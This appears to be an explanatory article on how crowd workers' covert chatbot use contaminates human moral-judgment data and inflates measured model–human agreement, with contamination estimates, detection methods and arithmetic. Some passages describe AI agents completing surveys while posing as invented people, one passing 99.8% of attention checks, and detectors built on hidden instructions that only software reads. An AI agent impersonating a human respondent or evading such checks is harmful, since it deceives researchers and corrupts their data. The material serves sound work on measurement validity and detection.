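# How model-generated answers hidden in human data inflate measured agreement between language models and people

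## How model answers enter human data and make the comparison circular

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draft advice, moderate online content and answer questions about right and wrong. To find out whether the models' judgments resemble people's, researchers usually ask a model and a group of people the same moral or political questions and count how often the answers agree. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) calls such agreement a common proxy for alignment, the field's word for whether a system acts on the values people want it to have.

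The people in these comparisons are often paid workers on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, who fill in questionnaires at home, where they can easily open a chatbot. If a worker submits a chatbot's answer as their own, the researcher records a model's judgment as human. When another model later gives the same answer, the researcher counts this as agreement with a person, even though it is agreement between two models. This can make models look closer to human opinion than they are.

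Much research is exposed to this problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 scored the model by comparing its verdicts with a reference standard, and many of the papers measured how well a model matched a group of crowd workers. *Beyond Verdicts* objects on philosophical grounds that reasonable people disagree about hard moral questions, so no set of labels can be called ground truth. Covert model use is a narrower problem, and it would remain even if the crowd's opinion were exactly the right target.

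### Four ways to score agreement

In every comparison, raters respond to items, which are short moral stories (vignettes) or opinion questions. Raters usually give bounded responses, choosing from fixed options or a rating scale instead of writing text. The researcher scores the tested model against their collected answers, called the human reference.

In an invented vignette, a landlord mistakenly refunds a departing tenant's deposit twice, and the tenant keeps the second payment because the landlord had left the heating broken all winter. Five workers are asked whether keeping it was morally wrong. Two say it was, and three say it was not. The tested model's answer is that it was wrong.

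The simplest score is the share of matching labels, so a model that agrees with two workers out of five gets 0.4. Human–human agreement is likewise how often two raters give the same answer. It often serves as a ceiling for a model's score, but only a rough one, because a model that always gives the popular answer can exceed it. Machidon and colleagues had three people label each of 500 moral items and found human–human agreement of 0.881. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because random guesses on a question with two options would match about half the time.

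Many studies first reduce the human ratings to a majority label, the answer that most raters gave, and then check whether the model matches it. On the deposit vignette, where the majority label is "not wrong", the model scores 0. Over the whole set that Machidon and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority label between 88.3% and 88.9% of the time. This method discards the split among raters, so an item on which people divided three to two counts the same as one on which they all agreed. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) object to earlier work on moral dilemmas for this reason.

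When raters use a scale, researchers often average the ratings for each item and correlate those averages with the model's ratings. Suppose the five workers also rate the tenant from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Their ratings are −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2, which average +0.4, and the model's rating is −3. Two other vignettes have human averages of −3 and +3, and the model rates them −4 and +3. The correlation across the three vignettes is 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion.

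Published correlations run higher than that. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, reported 0.95 for GPT-3.5 over 464 moral scenarios, using human ratings from five earlier papers. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, collected new ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 online participants and found correlations from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. But a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even if every rating is too extreme. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and his co-workers compared ChatGPT's predictions with the ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. They found a high correlation, but also clear gaps between the predictions and the ratings in 52 of the situations.

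Measuring the distance between answer distributions accounts for disagreement among people. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and compares how often it gives each answer with how often people do. If the model answers "wrong" every time and 40% of the workers do, the distance is 0.6, where 0 is a perfect match. Russo and colleagues measured this distance on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, and the best single models they tested were off by 0.25 on average. For scales with more than two options, there are several ways to calculate the distance. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, which gives the same result as the method above when there are only two options. Earth mover's distance also accounts for how far along the scale the answers would have to move for the distributions to match.

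### One pasted vignette

In a second version of this example, only the fifth worker's behavior changes. This worker would have answered "not wrong" and +2 but, being in a hurry, copies the vignette into a chatbot and asks what to put. The chatbot replies that keeping the money was wrong, a −3 on the scale. The worker selects "wrong" and −3, then collects the fee.

The researcher downloads five answers from five real people and counts three votes for "wrong" and two against. Nothing in the file marks the fifth answer as different. Some months later the chatbot's developer releases a new model, and someone tests it on this vignette. The new model shares much of its training with the old one and gives the same verdict of "wrong", −3. All four scores are better than they would have been against five unaided answers.

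| Score for the tested model | Five unaided answers | One answer from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matching labels | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Match with the majority label | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation of averages, three vignettes | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is closer) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The middle column shows the true agreement, which is the agreement the tested model would have with answers that people gave unaided, and the right-hand column shows the measured agreement. Inflation is measured agreement minus true agreement. For a distance, lower is better, so a fall counts as inflation. The contaminating model is the one that supplied the worker's answer. The tested model is the same in both columns, so a difference between them does not mean that it has become better at matching people's unaided answers.

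The example exaggerates the effect of pasted answers. One label in five is a far larger share than the best field evidence from Prolific suggests, the vote was three to two, and a small change in the labels can greatly change a correlation over only three vignettes. If the honest workers had voted four to nothing, the pasted answer would not have changed the majority label. If the fifth worker had also thought "wrong", the label and the scores would have been the same. A tested model that disagreed with the chatbot by answering "not wrong" would have lost points because of the worker's shortcut, so pasted answers can also lower measured agreement.

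The comparison becomes circular only if a model produced the label, the label differs from what the person would have said, and the tested model is more likely to match it than the person's own answer. This is easiest to imagine when both models belong to the same family, meaning they come from one developer and share training data, a base model or training methods. It may also happen, more weakly, across developers. In the data of Machidon and colleagues, three leading models from rival developers agreed with one another at a rate of 0.912, slightly above the 0.881 among the human raters.

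The contamination rate, written *c*, is the share of individual labels in the human reference that a model produced. People easily confuse it with the share of workers or submissions that used a model, which can be larger. Suppose 100 workers each label 50 vignettes in one sitting, and ten of them each paste five vignettes into a chatbot. Ten per cent of workers and of submissions used a model, but only 50 of the 5,000 labels came from one, so *c* is 1%.

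Real data show gaps at least as wide. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched donated ChatGPT histories to Prolific records and found that 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, but assistance appeared in only 1% of submissions. Even within those submissions, the timing suggested that workers consulted the chatbot on particular questions and answered the rest alone. The share of workers who use chatbots is therefore a poor guide to *c*.

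### Three routes, and which of them close the circle

Pasting a vignette into a model is only one way that model answers can enter human data. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full delegation, partial mediation and spillover.

In full delegation, the worker hands the entire study to an agent, a language model that controls a web browser. The agent reads the instructions, clicks through the consent form and completes the questionnaire, though the worker may need to step in briefly to pass a test meant to stop bots. Every label in such a submission comes from a model, so delegation can make the comparison between models and people circular for every item the submission covers.

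Partial mediation covers everything short of full delegation, and Rilla and colleagues see no clear cutoff between the two. The effect on agreement scores depends on what the worker asked for. A worker who has a chatbot translate the vignette and then chooses an answer independently has given a human answer, perhaps slightly influenced by the translation. But if the worker asks which option to pick and picks it, the answer is the model's, and the effect on that item is the same as full delegation. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a later taxonomy with the same three pathways, distinguishes help that shapes the response process from help that affects only how the response is expressed.

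When a worker reads a chatbot's opinion and partly adopts it, the answer can't be counted as entirely the person's or the model's. It is probably closer to the model's opinion than the worker's own answer would have been, because raters who are openly shown a model's suggestions shift their labels toward them, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) advises against evaluating a model with labels that the same model influenced.

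Spillover occurs when people change their behaviour because they expect models to be present, even if none are. For example, a player in an economic game who suspects that their partner is a bot may cooperate less. This can badly distort a study, but the answers are still human. Spillover puts no copied verdicts into the reference for a related model to match, so it adds nothing to *c* and does not by itself make the comparison circular.

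Earlier chatbot use might also raise agreement in a subtler way, through after-effects that Rilla and colleagues count as spillover. They point to evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared. If moral opinions drifted toward those of chatbots in the same way, models would agree with people more often, but this would be true agreement with what people now think. Spillover can also make the other two routes more common, because workers who see chatbot use as normal have less reason to avoid it.

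Fixed answer options make copied answers hard to spot. Free text sometimes contains clear evidence that a model wrote it, such as the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", which Rilla and colleagues received as a response in their own studies. A click on "wrong" contains no such evidence. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that existing detection methods, which often rely on rich data such as text, do not suit multiple-choice labels. People also use chatbots for bounded responses, which featured in about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified.

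Researchers sometimes keep answers in their data even when they suspect a model wrote them. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four had seen answers they believed a model had written, and six of those 44 (13.6%) had kept such answers without any special treatment. The survey does not link these six to the 58 who were evaluating models, so it cannot establish that suspect answers were used to evaluate a model, though some probably were.

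### The warning of 2023

Soon after the public gained access to chatbots, researchers began to worry that crowd workers might be using them to produce supposedly human data. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) were the first to state this worry clearly, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* in June 2023. They observed that researchers who were unsure how far to trust language models would be tempted to have crowd workers check the models' outputs or build human gold-standard data for comparison, even though those workers might be using the models themselves.

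Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk condense medical abstracts into short summaries, and estimated that a third or more of the summaries came from a chatbot. The 44 workers wrote only 46 summaries, so the share of workers who used a chatbot was nearly the same as the share of summaries that came from one. In a questionnaire with dozens of items, those two shares can differ. The researchers complained that such data would no longer be the human standard a researcher wanted, and that anyone content with a model's answers could get them more cheaply by asking the model directly. They did not say whether such data would raise or lower a tested model's score.

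Evaluators already know that circularity can arise when they openly use a language model as a judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of errors in using language models to judge search systems, describes how the judging model's output can leak into the design or training of the system under test, so that the evaluation partly confirms itself. The paper recommends bringing in human annotators as a safeguard. This works if the annotators answer for themselves, but if some of them covertly ask a chatbot, the circularity returns in the human annotations, where evaluators have little reason to look for it.

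Whether this matters in practice depends on how large the inflation is at the contamination rates researchers have measured, and on which tested models gain most from it. Equal gains would make all the scores somewhat too high without changing the ranking, but the ranking itself could be wrong if models related to the chatbot that workers favour gained more than the rest.

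## How often online participants let a chatbot answer

Researchers who study chatbot use among online participants have reported rates from 1% to more than 80%. Most of these figures are shares of workers, submissions or written answers, whereas the contamination rate *c* is a share of labels. A realistic estimate of *c* for moral and opinion data therefore has to account for what each team counted, on which platform and for what kind of task.

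### Donated chat histories

Sehgal and colleagues came closest to observing workers directly. In July and August 2026, they asked 767 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada for their Prolific records, which give the start and end time of every submission. These workers all used ChatGPT at least once a week and had already donated their chat histories to an unrelated study. Of the 425 who sent their records, 408 had usable ones, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

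The researchers then compared the two sets of timestamps. In 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%, the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing. Some of these messages were unrelated to the study, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied an answer or contributed materially to one in each exchange. The model identified such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author coded 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand, and 88 of those labels matched the model's. Classifier mistakes matter little because the rate could not exceed 1.76% even if every message sent during a study had produced an answer.

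This design suits moral labels better than most because a worker who reads ChatGPT's verdict and clicks the matching option pastes nothing into the survey but still has the conversation in their history. Of the affected submissions, 52.6% involved help with bounded responses, such as choices and ratings, and 55.1% involved help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. Moral labels are usually both bounded and subjective. The two groups overlap in between 7.7% and 52.6% of the affected submissions, so between 0.08% and 0.53% of all submissions contained both kinds of help, though not necessarily on the same question.

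A few workers made most of the submissions that involved ChatGPT. About 68% of the 408 workers had used it on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had done so on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, made 64.1% of the affected submissions, and without them the overall rate falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. These figures imply that the 21 made roughly 82,000 submissions and used ChatGPT on about 5.5% of them. That is an average, so some of the 21 may have used it far more often.

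The 1% is an imperfect estimate for Prolific as a whole. Sehgal and colleagues had only ChatGPT histories, so their count misses any help from other chatbots or AI services, such as Gemini or Claude, which 76.5% of the donors said they used more than once a month. The sample may also overstate use, because everyone in it used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the Prolific workers the team surveyed, and heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to use it on studies. The researchers do not say whether the estimate is too high or too low overall. Their total also includes submissions that workers abandoned or that ended at a screening question, where there is little to ask a chatbot about, so the rate among finished questionnaires may be a little higher. Workers with something to hide could have refused to share their records, although those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much as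 those who agreed.

Researchers do not seem to notice these submissions. They approved 99.6% of them for payment, almost exactly the rate for unassisted work. Sixty of the submissions with a recorded payment decision came from studies whose instructions plainly banned AI, and researchers paid for all 60. Prolific offers a detector for model-written answers, but it screens only open-ended questions.

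### Asking the workers

Self-reports are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific workers whether they used language models to help with open-ended survey questions. About two-thirds said never, a quarter said sometimes, and fewer than 10% said very frequently, according to Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024). Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) gives the share who had used one as 34.3%. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, which wouldn't apply to a closed question with the options "wrong" and "not wrong".

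Sehgal and colleagues got lower figures from their own survey of 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answers. Each person sees a short list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some people's list includes an extra statement about using AI, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people for whom that statement is true. That share was 14.2%, too close to the 11.3% from direct questioning to show that anonymity made people more candid.

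Neither number fits well with the chat histories. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of those have used it on a study, then at least 43% of all workers have done so. Forgetting probably explains some of the gap, since the donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each and a single question to ChatGPT two years ago was enough to put a worker among the 68%. A single classifier error was also enough, so the 68% is less reliable than the 1%. Studies that compare what participants admit with what they do show that concealment also contributes to the gap.

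### Signs of pasting and typing

Most detection studies rely on traces of chatbot use in written answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, moved the summarising task of the 2023 Mechanical Turk study to Prolific, where 161 workers each summarised a scientific abstract. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries people had written before chatbots were available and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used it to estimate that 33% to 35% of the workers' summaries were model-written, depending on how they turned its probabilities into a total. Data on copying and pasting, which the classifier did not use, gave the estimate some support. The classifier labelled 55% of summaries as synthetic when the worker had pasted text, and 9% when the worker had not.

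In a second experiment, with 720 workers, estimated model use was 27.6% when the researchers imposed no restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when they asked people not to use a model and displayed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. Using the most reliable signs, the researchers identified 31 workers who had used a model, only 11 of whom admitted it.

The researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for models. The task is close to a worst case for Prolific, and a poor guide to how people behave when they just have to read a short story and press one button.

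In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted answers that pointed to AI or some other outside source, even though the studies had measures to deter this. Some may have got help from another person. The flagged participants were more than twice as likely as the rest to share a location with another participant.

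*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) compared platforms using a survey about drones and privacy that mixed multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Participants were flagged for suspected chatbot use if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted to using a chatbot. On Prolific, 8% were flagged in the basic five-minute version, 2% in a ten-minute version and none in a version that asked people not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, 83.7% were flagged. Each group had about 50 people, so the 8% is four participants and the differences within Prolific could be chance. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. However, 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

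None of the 150 people on Prolific admitted to using a model, but their answers could still suggest it. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users across both platforms named a scientist, and six of them chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist.

The most useful result in this study for moral labels comes from a multiple-choice question that checked whether people had understood a paragraph. Only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users got it right, against 90.9% of everyone else, even though ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them. The researchers think some people had a chatbot write their open-ended answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. The participants whom Asher and colleagues flagged were also less consistent than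 others on questionnaire scales, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the 8% and 9% overstate how often a model chose a rating. The careless ratings would make the human reference noisier without adding a model's opinions to it.

The 45% figure that sometimes appears in this literature needs the most caution and is best read as an upper bound for one page of one study. It comes from a Prolific pilot study that Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. They tracked a page with an open-ended question and found that 45% of participants copied or pasted something, or tried to. They call these potential cases of chatbot use, though many of the answers read like a chatbot's. People also copy and paste for ordinary reasons. In the conditions where Xu and Malkin allowed copying and pasting, 30.7% of participants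 did so at least once, but only 23% met the stricter test for suspected chatbot use.

Most researchers who collect crowd data have no keystroke logs and rely on reading the answers to spot model-generated ones. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen answers they attributed to a model. Of those researchers, 63.6% mentioned an AI-like writing style as a sign, while 11.4% had used automated detectors.

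### Autonomous agents, and a dispute about them

An agent that completes a whole questionnaire contaminates every label in it, so even a few agents would matter. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like scripted bots than language models. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots the team ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

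Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests and included a comparison group that most studies lack, 211 people who took the survey in person. They checked typing rhythm, hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and asked questions that a model can answer and an ordinary person can't. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. The failure rate on Prolific was 6.0%, statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate. It was 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 11.8% on Cint Theorem, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on Qualtrics panels and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk.

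A person who looks up an answer and pastes it in can also fail these tests, so not every failure is an agent. The researchers warn that their tests may miss someone who only occasionally consults a chatbot. A sophisticated agent could also pass. A designer with full knowledge of the tests built one that the tests never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1.

Researchers publicly disputed the size of the problem in 2026. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had built an agent that posed as an invented person and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. He called such agents a potential existential threat to online surveys but conceded that "we lack a precise metric of the scope of the problem". Early in 2026, he and Samuel Frederick published a letter, describing the evidence for contamination in its title as "real and substantial".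 They had audited one platform by looking at typing speed and pasting. Sehgal and colleagues cite the letter for a projection that assumes a 4.4% rate of AI assistance, more than four times the rate they observed themselves.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) criticise both papers for conflating three very different things: a person asking a chatbot for help, an agent completing a survey that someone hands to it, and an agent maintaining an account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over many studies. They say that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that the third is much harder. They also argue that Westwood and Frederick apparently skipped the usual deterrents and filters, so a typical researcher would see a lower rate. Finally, they object that Westwood withheld his code and that the letter came without its questionnaire, sampling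 protocol or analysis.

Two of the reply's five authors declare ties to Prolific: Andrew Gordon works for the company, and David Rothschild used to advise it. After the journal *PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026, the authors published it as submitted. Prolific also funded Gordon's survey of ten platforms and built the tool that detected the agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on that survey. He cited Prolific's financial stake in the outcome and said that outsiders couldn't verify the claims because the company had not released its tool. Still, Gordon and Rothschild co-wrote the summarising study, which gave one of the highest rates for Prolific, so their ties to the company haven't kept them from publishing results unfavourable to it.

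Others who play down the threat have interests too. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, called it "more hypothetical than empirical" in an open letter. Leib Litman, co-founder of the rival platform CloudResearch, says his company can identify agents with almost complete accuracy. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he blames people who fake their way into surveys for money. His team investigated Mechanical Turk accounts that looked like bots and found people, apparently in India, many of whom spoke little English. Westwood agrees in the same article that people rushing to get paid are still probably the most common source of fraud.

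Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested from response times that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets, but later accepted that the patterns were not evidence of bots. Chetverikov had shown this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* by reanalysing the data and comparing them with a similar task done offline. The original team accepted the finding in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but maintained that agents can perform such experiments.

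Evidence from outside the companies supports Rothschild's side on how many agents there are now, at least on Prolific. Zhang and colleagues found hardly more failures on Prolific than among people taking part in person. Westwood is right that an undisclosed detection tool is weak evidence, but the case for low rates on Prolific no longer depends on it. The objection about missing quality controls is less convincing for moral labels. Filters for written text don't work on ratings, a chatbot passes attention checks easily, and the deterrents that Rothschild and colleagues recommend cut chatbot use by less than half in the summarising experiment.

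### From workers and submissions to labels

Much of the disagreement between the published figures disappears once the units are side by side.

| Source | Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Prolific, all kinds of study | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Prolific, weekly ChatGPT users | Workers who had ever done it | 68% |
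| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | Prolific | Workers who reported ever doing it | 11–14% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, open-ended questions | Workers who reported ever doing it | 34% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) | Prolific, summarising abstracts | Summaries, one per worker | 33–35% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, three studies | Participants with outsourced answers | about 9% |
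| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, basic survey | Participants under suspicion | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, basic survey | Participants under suspicion | 84% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Nine platforms / Mechanical Turk | Apparent agents | up to 1% / 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven platforms | Respondents failing an AI test | 6–41% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, one open-ended page | Participants who copied or pasted | 45% |

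The share of workers who have ever used a chatbot on a study can only grow with time, even if each of them does it only once a year. The share of submissions made with a chatbot need not grow, and Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable rise in it over more than three years. People are more tempted to use a chatbot for long writing tasks than for short questionnaires, and in the chat histories, chatbot use was more common in studies that paid more or took longer. Labelling several hundred moral vignettes is long, repetitive work, so chatbot use may be higher there than the average across all Prolific studies.

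None of the rows counts labels. If all submissions contain the same number of labels, the conversion is

*c* = *s* × *f*

where *s* is the share of submissions in which a model answered something and *f* is the average share of labels it supplied within those submissions. For an agent that completes the whole questionnaire, *f* is 1. For a person who consults a chatbot, it is usually much lower.

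The chat histories allow a rough estimate. Of the affected submissions, 40% contained only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the other 60%, the time between the first and last message covered a median of 29% of the study. If a worker labels 50 vignettes at a steady pace, a single exchange determines one label, and several exchanges determine every label between the first and the last, then *f* is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.18. With *s* at 1.00%, *c* is roughly 0.2%.

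A single exchange can cover more than one vignette, since a worker can paste in a whole page or upload a screenshot. If each single exchange covered the entire questionnaire, *f* would rise to 0.57 and *c* to about 0.6%. If workers also get as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT, both estimates of *c* double, giving a range of about 0.4% to 1.1%. The true rate for ratings and choices could well be lower, because nearly half of the affected submissions involved no bounded response.

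Averages like these can mislead about any one dataset, because chatbot use can be concentrated in a few participants. Suppose ten people each label the same 500 vignettes in one submission, and each submission has a 1% chance of coming from someone who lets a chatbot do all of it. About 90% of such datasets would contain no model answers. In roughly 9% of them, one rater would have used a chatbot for everything, and *c* would be 10%. The average *c* over many datasets would be 1%, but no single dataset could have that value. If 1,000 people each labelled five vignettes instead, *c* would be close to 1% in nearly every dataset.

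Small groups of raters are therefore the most exposed, and the risk grows if a project lets each person take several batches. A heavy chatbot user who takes 20 batches of a labelling job supplies 20 times as many labels as someone who takes one. The 21 heaviest users in the chat histories didn't use ChatGPT for every study, which suggests they picked the studies where it saved them the most effort. Chatbot use in a tedious study could therefore be much higher than the 5.5% average.

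### Three working values for *c*

For labels that researchers collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, *c* is practically zero. For later data, three values cover the plausible range.

About 1% is a sensible figure for a large group of raters on Prolific or a platform with similar controls. It is near the top of the range calculated from the chat histories, so it probably overstates the problem for most such datasets. The margin allows for the possibility that moral labelling is duller than the average study. The highest agent rate that Gordon and colleagues found outside Mechanical Turk was 1%, which would also give a *c* of about 1% if all the apparent agents were language models.

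A value of about 10% represents a bad dataset from a good platform, or a fairly ordinary one from a platform with weaker controls. Asher and colleagues flagged 9% of participants on Prolific, and Zhang and colleagues found failure rates between 8% and 20% on the five platforms between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. At these rates, model-generated labels would reach 10% only if most of the participants who were flagged or failed took nearly all their labels from a model, and the evidence on multiple-choice questions suggests that many don't. In a dataset with only ten raters, though, one person who takes every label from a model is enough to reach 10%.

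The highest value, about 30%, is a stress test. It matches the share of model-written summaries on Prolific, but no study has found a similar share for ratings or choices on that platform. A 30% share is possible on Mechanical Turk. If 84% of workers use a chatbot, as in Xu and Malkin's survey, they would need to take just over a third of their labels from it. If the figure is instead 41%, the failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found, they would need to take about three-quarters, and scripted bots and careless people probably account for many of those failures. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so this case mainly concerns existing datasets. A share this high can also arise on any platform when only three people rate each item, because one rater who delegates everything supplies a third of the labels.

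## The arithmetic of inflated agreement

How much a contamination rate of 1%, 10% or 30% adds to a model's score depends on how the researcher calculates the score. The effect is easiest to calculate when the score is the share of matching labels.

Let A(T,H) be the true agreement between the tested model, T, and people, H, and let A(T,M) be how often T gives the same answer as the contaminating model, M. If a researcher picks a label at random from the human reference, there is a chance of *c* that a model produced it and a chance of 1 − *c* that it is a person's own answer. The tested model matches people's own labels at the rate A(T,H) and the pasted ones at the rate A(T,M), so its score is a weighted average of the two rates:

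measured agreement = (1 − *c*) · A(T,H) + *c* · A(T,M)

Subtracting the true agreement gives the inflation:

inflation = *c* · [A(T,M) − A(T,H)]

The part in brackets is the gap between how well the tested model matches the contaminating model and how well it matches people. If that gap is zero, the measured agreement is not inflated, even if a model produced most of the labels.

As an illustration, suppose the tested model matches people 65% of the time and the contaminating model 90% of the time.

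| *c* | Measured agreement | Inflation | Upper bound on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6525 | +0.0025 | +0.0035 |
| 10% | 0.675 | +0.025 | +0.035 |
| 30% | 0.725 | +0.075 | +0.105 |

The last column shows what would happen if the tested model agreed with every pasted answer. The inflation would then reach its maximum, *c* · [1 − A(T,H)], which a researcher can calculate for any assumed true agreement without knowing which chatbot the workers used. This maximum falls as true agreement rises. At *c* = 10%, a model that truly matches people 88% of the time can gain at most 0.012 in measured agreement.

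The two invented rates are within the range researchers have observed. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models' decisions on 100 dilemmas with human votes and found agreement between 62% and 88%. Each model also faced the dilemmas twice, with and without a description of the consequences, and made the same decision 73% to 97% of the time. So even if the workers used the same model that is being tested, it may not reach the upper bound, because workers word their requests differently from researchers.

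On simple moral verdicts the gap can be much smaller than 0.25. The three leading models that Machidon and colleagues tested agreed with one another at a rate of 0.912. The paper reports how often the models matched the majority label, not individual labels, but a range for their agreement with individual people can be worked out. With three raters and two options, human–human agreement of 0.881 means that the raters were unanimous on about 82% of items and split two to one on the rest. The models' agreement with individual people must then lie between roughly 0.82 and 0.90, so the gap is between 0.01 and 0.09. If one label in ten had come from a similar model, the inflation would have been less than 0.01.

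The gap was wider on a harder question. Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models to choose one of four reasons why an excuse for neglecting a duty was good or bad. The leading models agreed with one another 76.7% of the time, whereas people and models agreed only 53.7% of the time. That gap of 23 percentage points is close to the one in the illustration, though the 53.7% also includes some weaker models.

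### Who pastes, and on which items

The formula assumes that workers who use a chatbot would otherwise have given typical answers, and that they use it evenly across items. Without those assumptions, the inflation is still *c* times a gap, but the gap has to be calculated on the pasted answers alone. It is the rate at which the tested model matches those answers, minus the rate at which it would have matched the same workers' own answers on the same items.

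For the vignette about the tenant's deposit, the simple formula gives an inflation of 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12, but the score actually rose by 0.20 because the hurried worker was one of the three who disagreed with the chatbot. The formula gives the average rise if any of the five workers was equally likely to paste the chatbot's answer. In the worst case, every pasted answer replaces a disagreement, and the inflation equals *c*.

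People who paste may well be unusual, and some might otherwise have clicked at random. A random click on a two-option question matches any model half the time. Replacing it with an answer that the tested model matches 90% of the time gives a gap of 0.40 instead of 0.25, so the inflation at *c* = 10% would be 0.04.

Inflation also depends on which items workers give to a chatbot, because agreement varies from item to item. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students classify the same texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with people, and with one another, mainly on the texts that also divided the students. Suppose half the vignettes in a set are easy and half are hard. The tested model matches people's answers on 90% of the easy vignettes and 40% of the hard ones, and it matches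 the contaminating model's answers on 98% and 82%. The averages are still 65% for people and 90% for the contaminating model. But if workers consult a chatbot only about the hard vignettes, a *c* of 10% over the whole set inflates agreement by 0.042. If they consult it only about the easy ones, the same *c* inflates agreement by 0.008.

Workers who paste in model answers to save time have little reason to do so only for the hard questions.

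### When pasted answers lower the score

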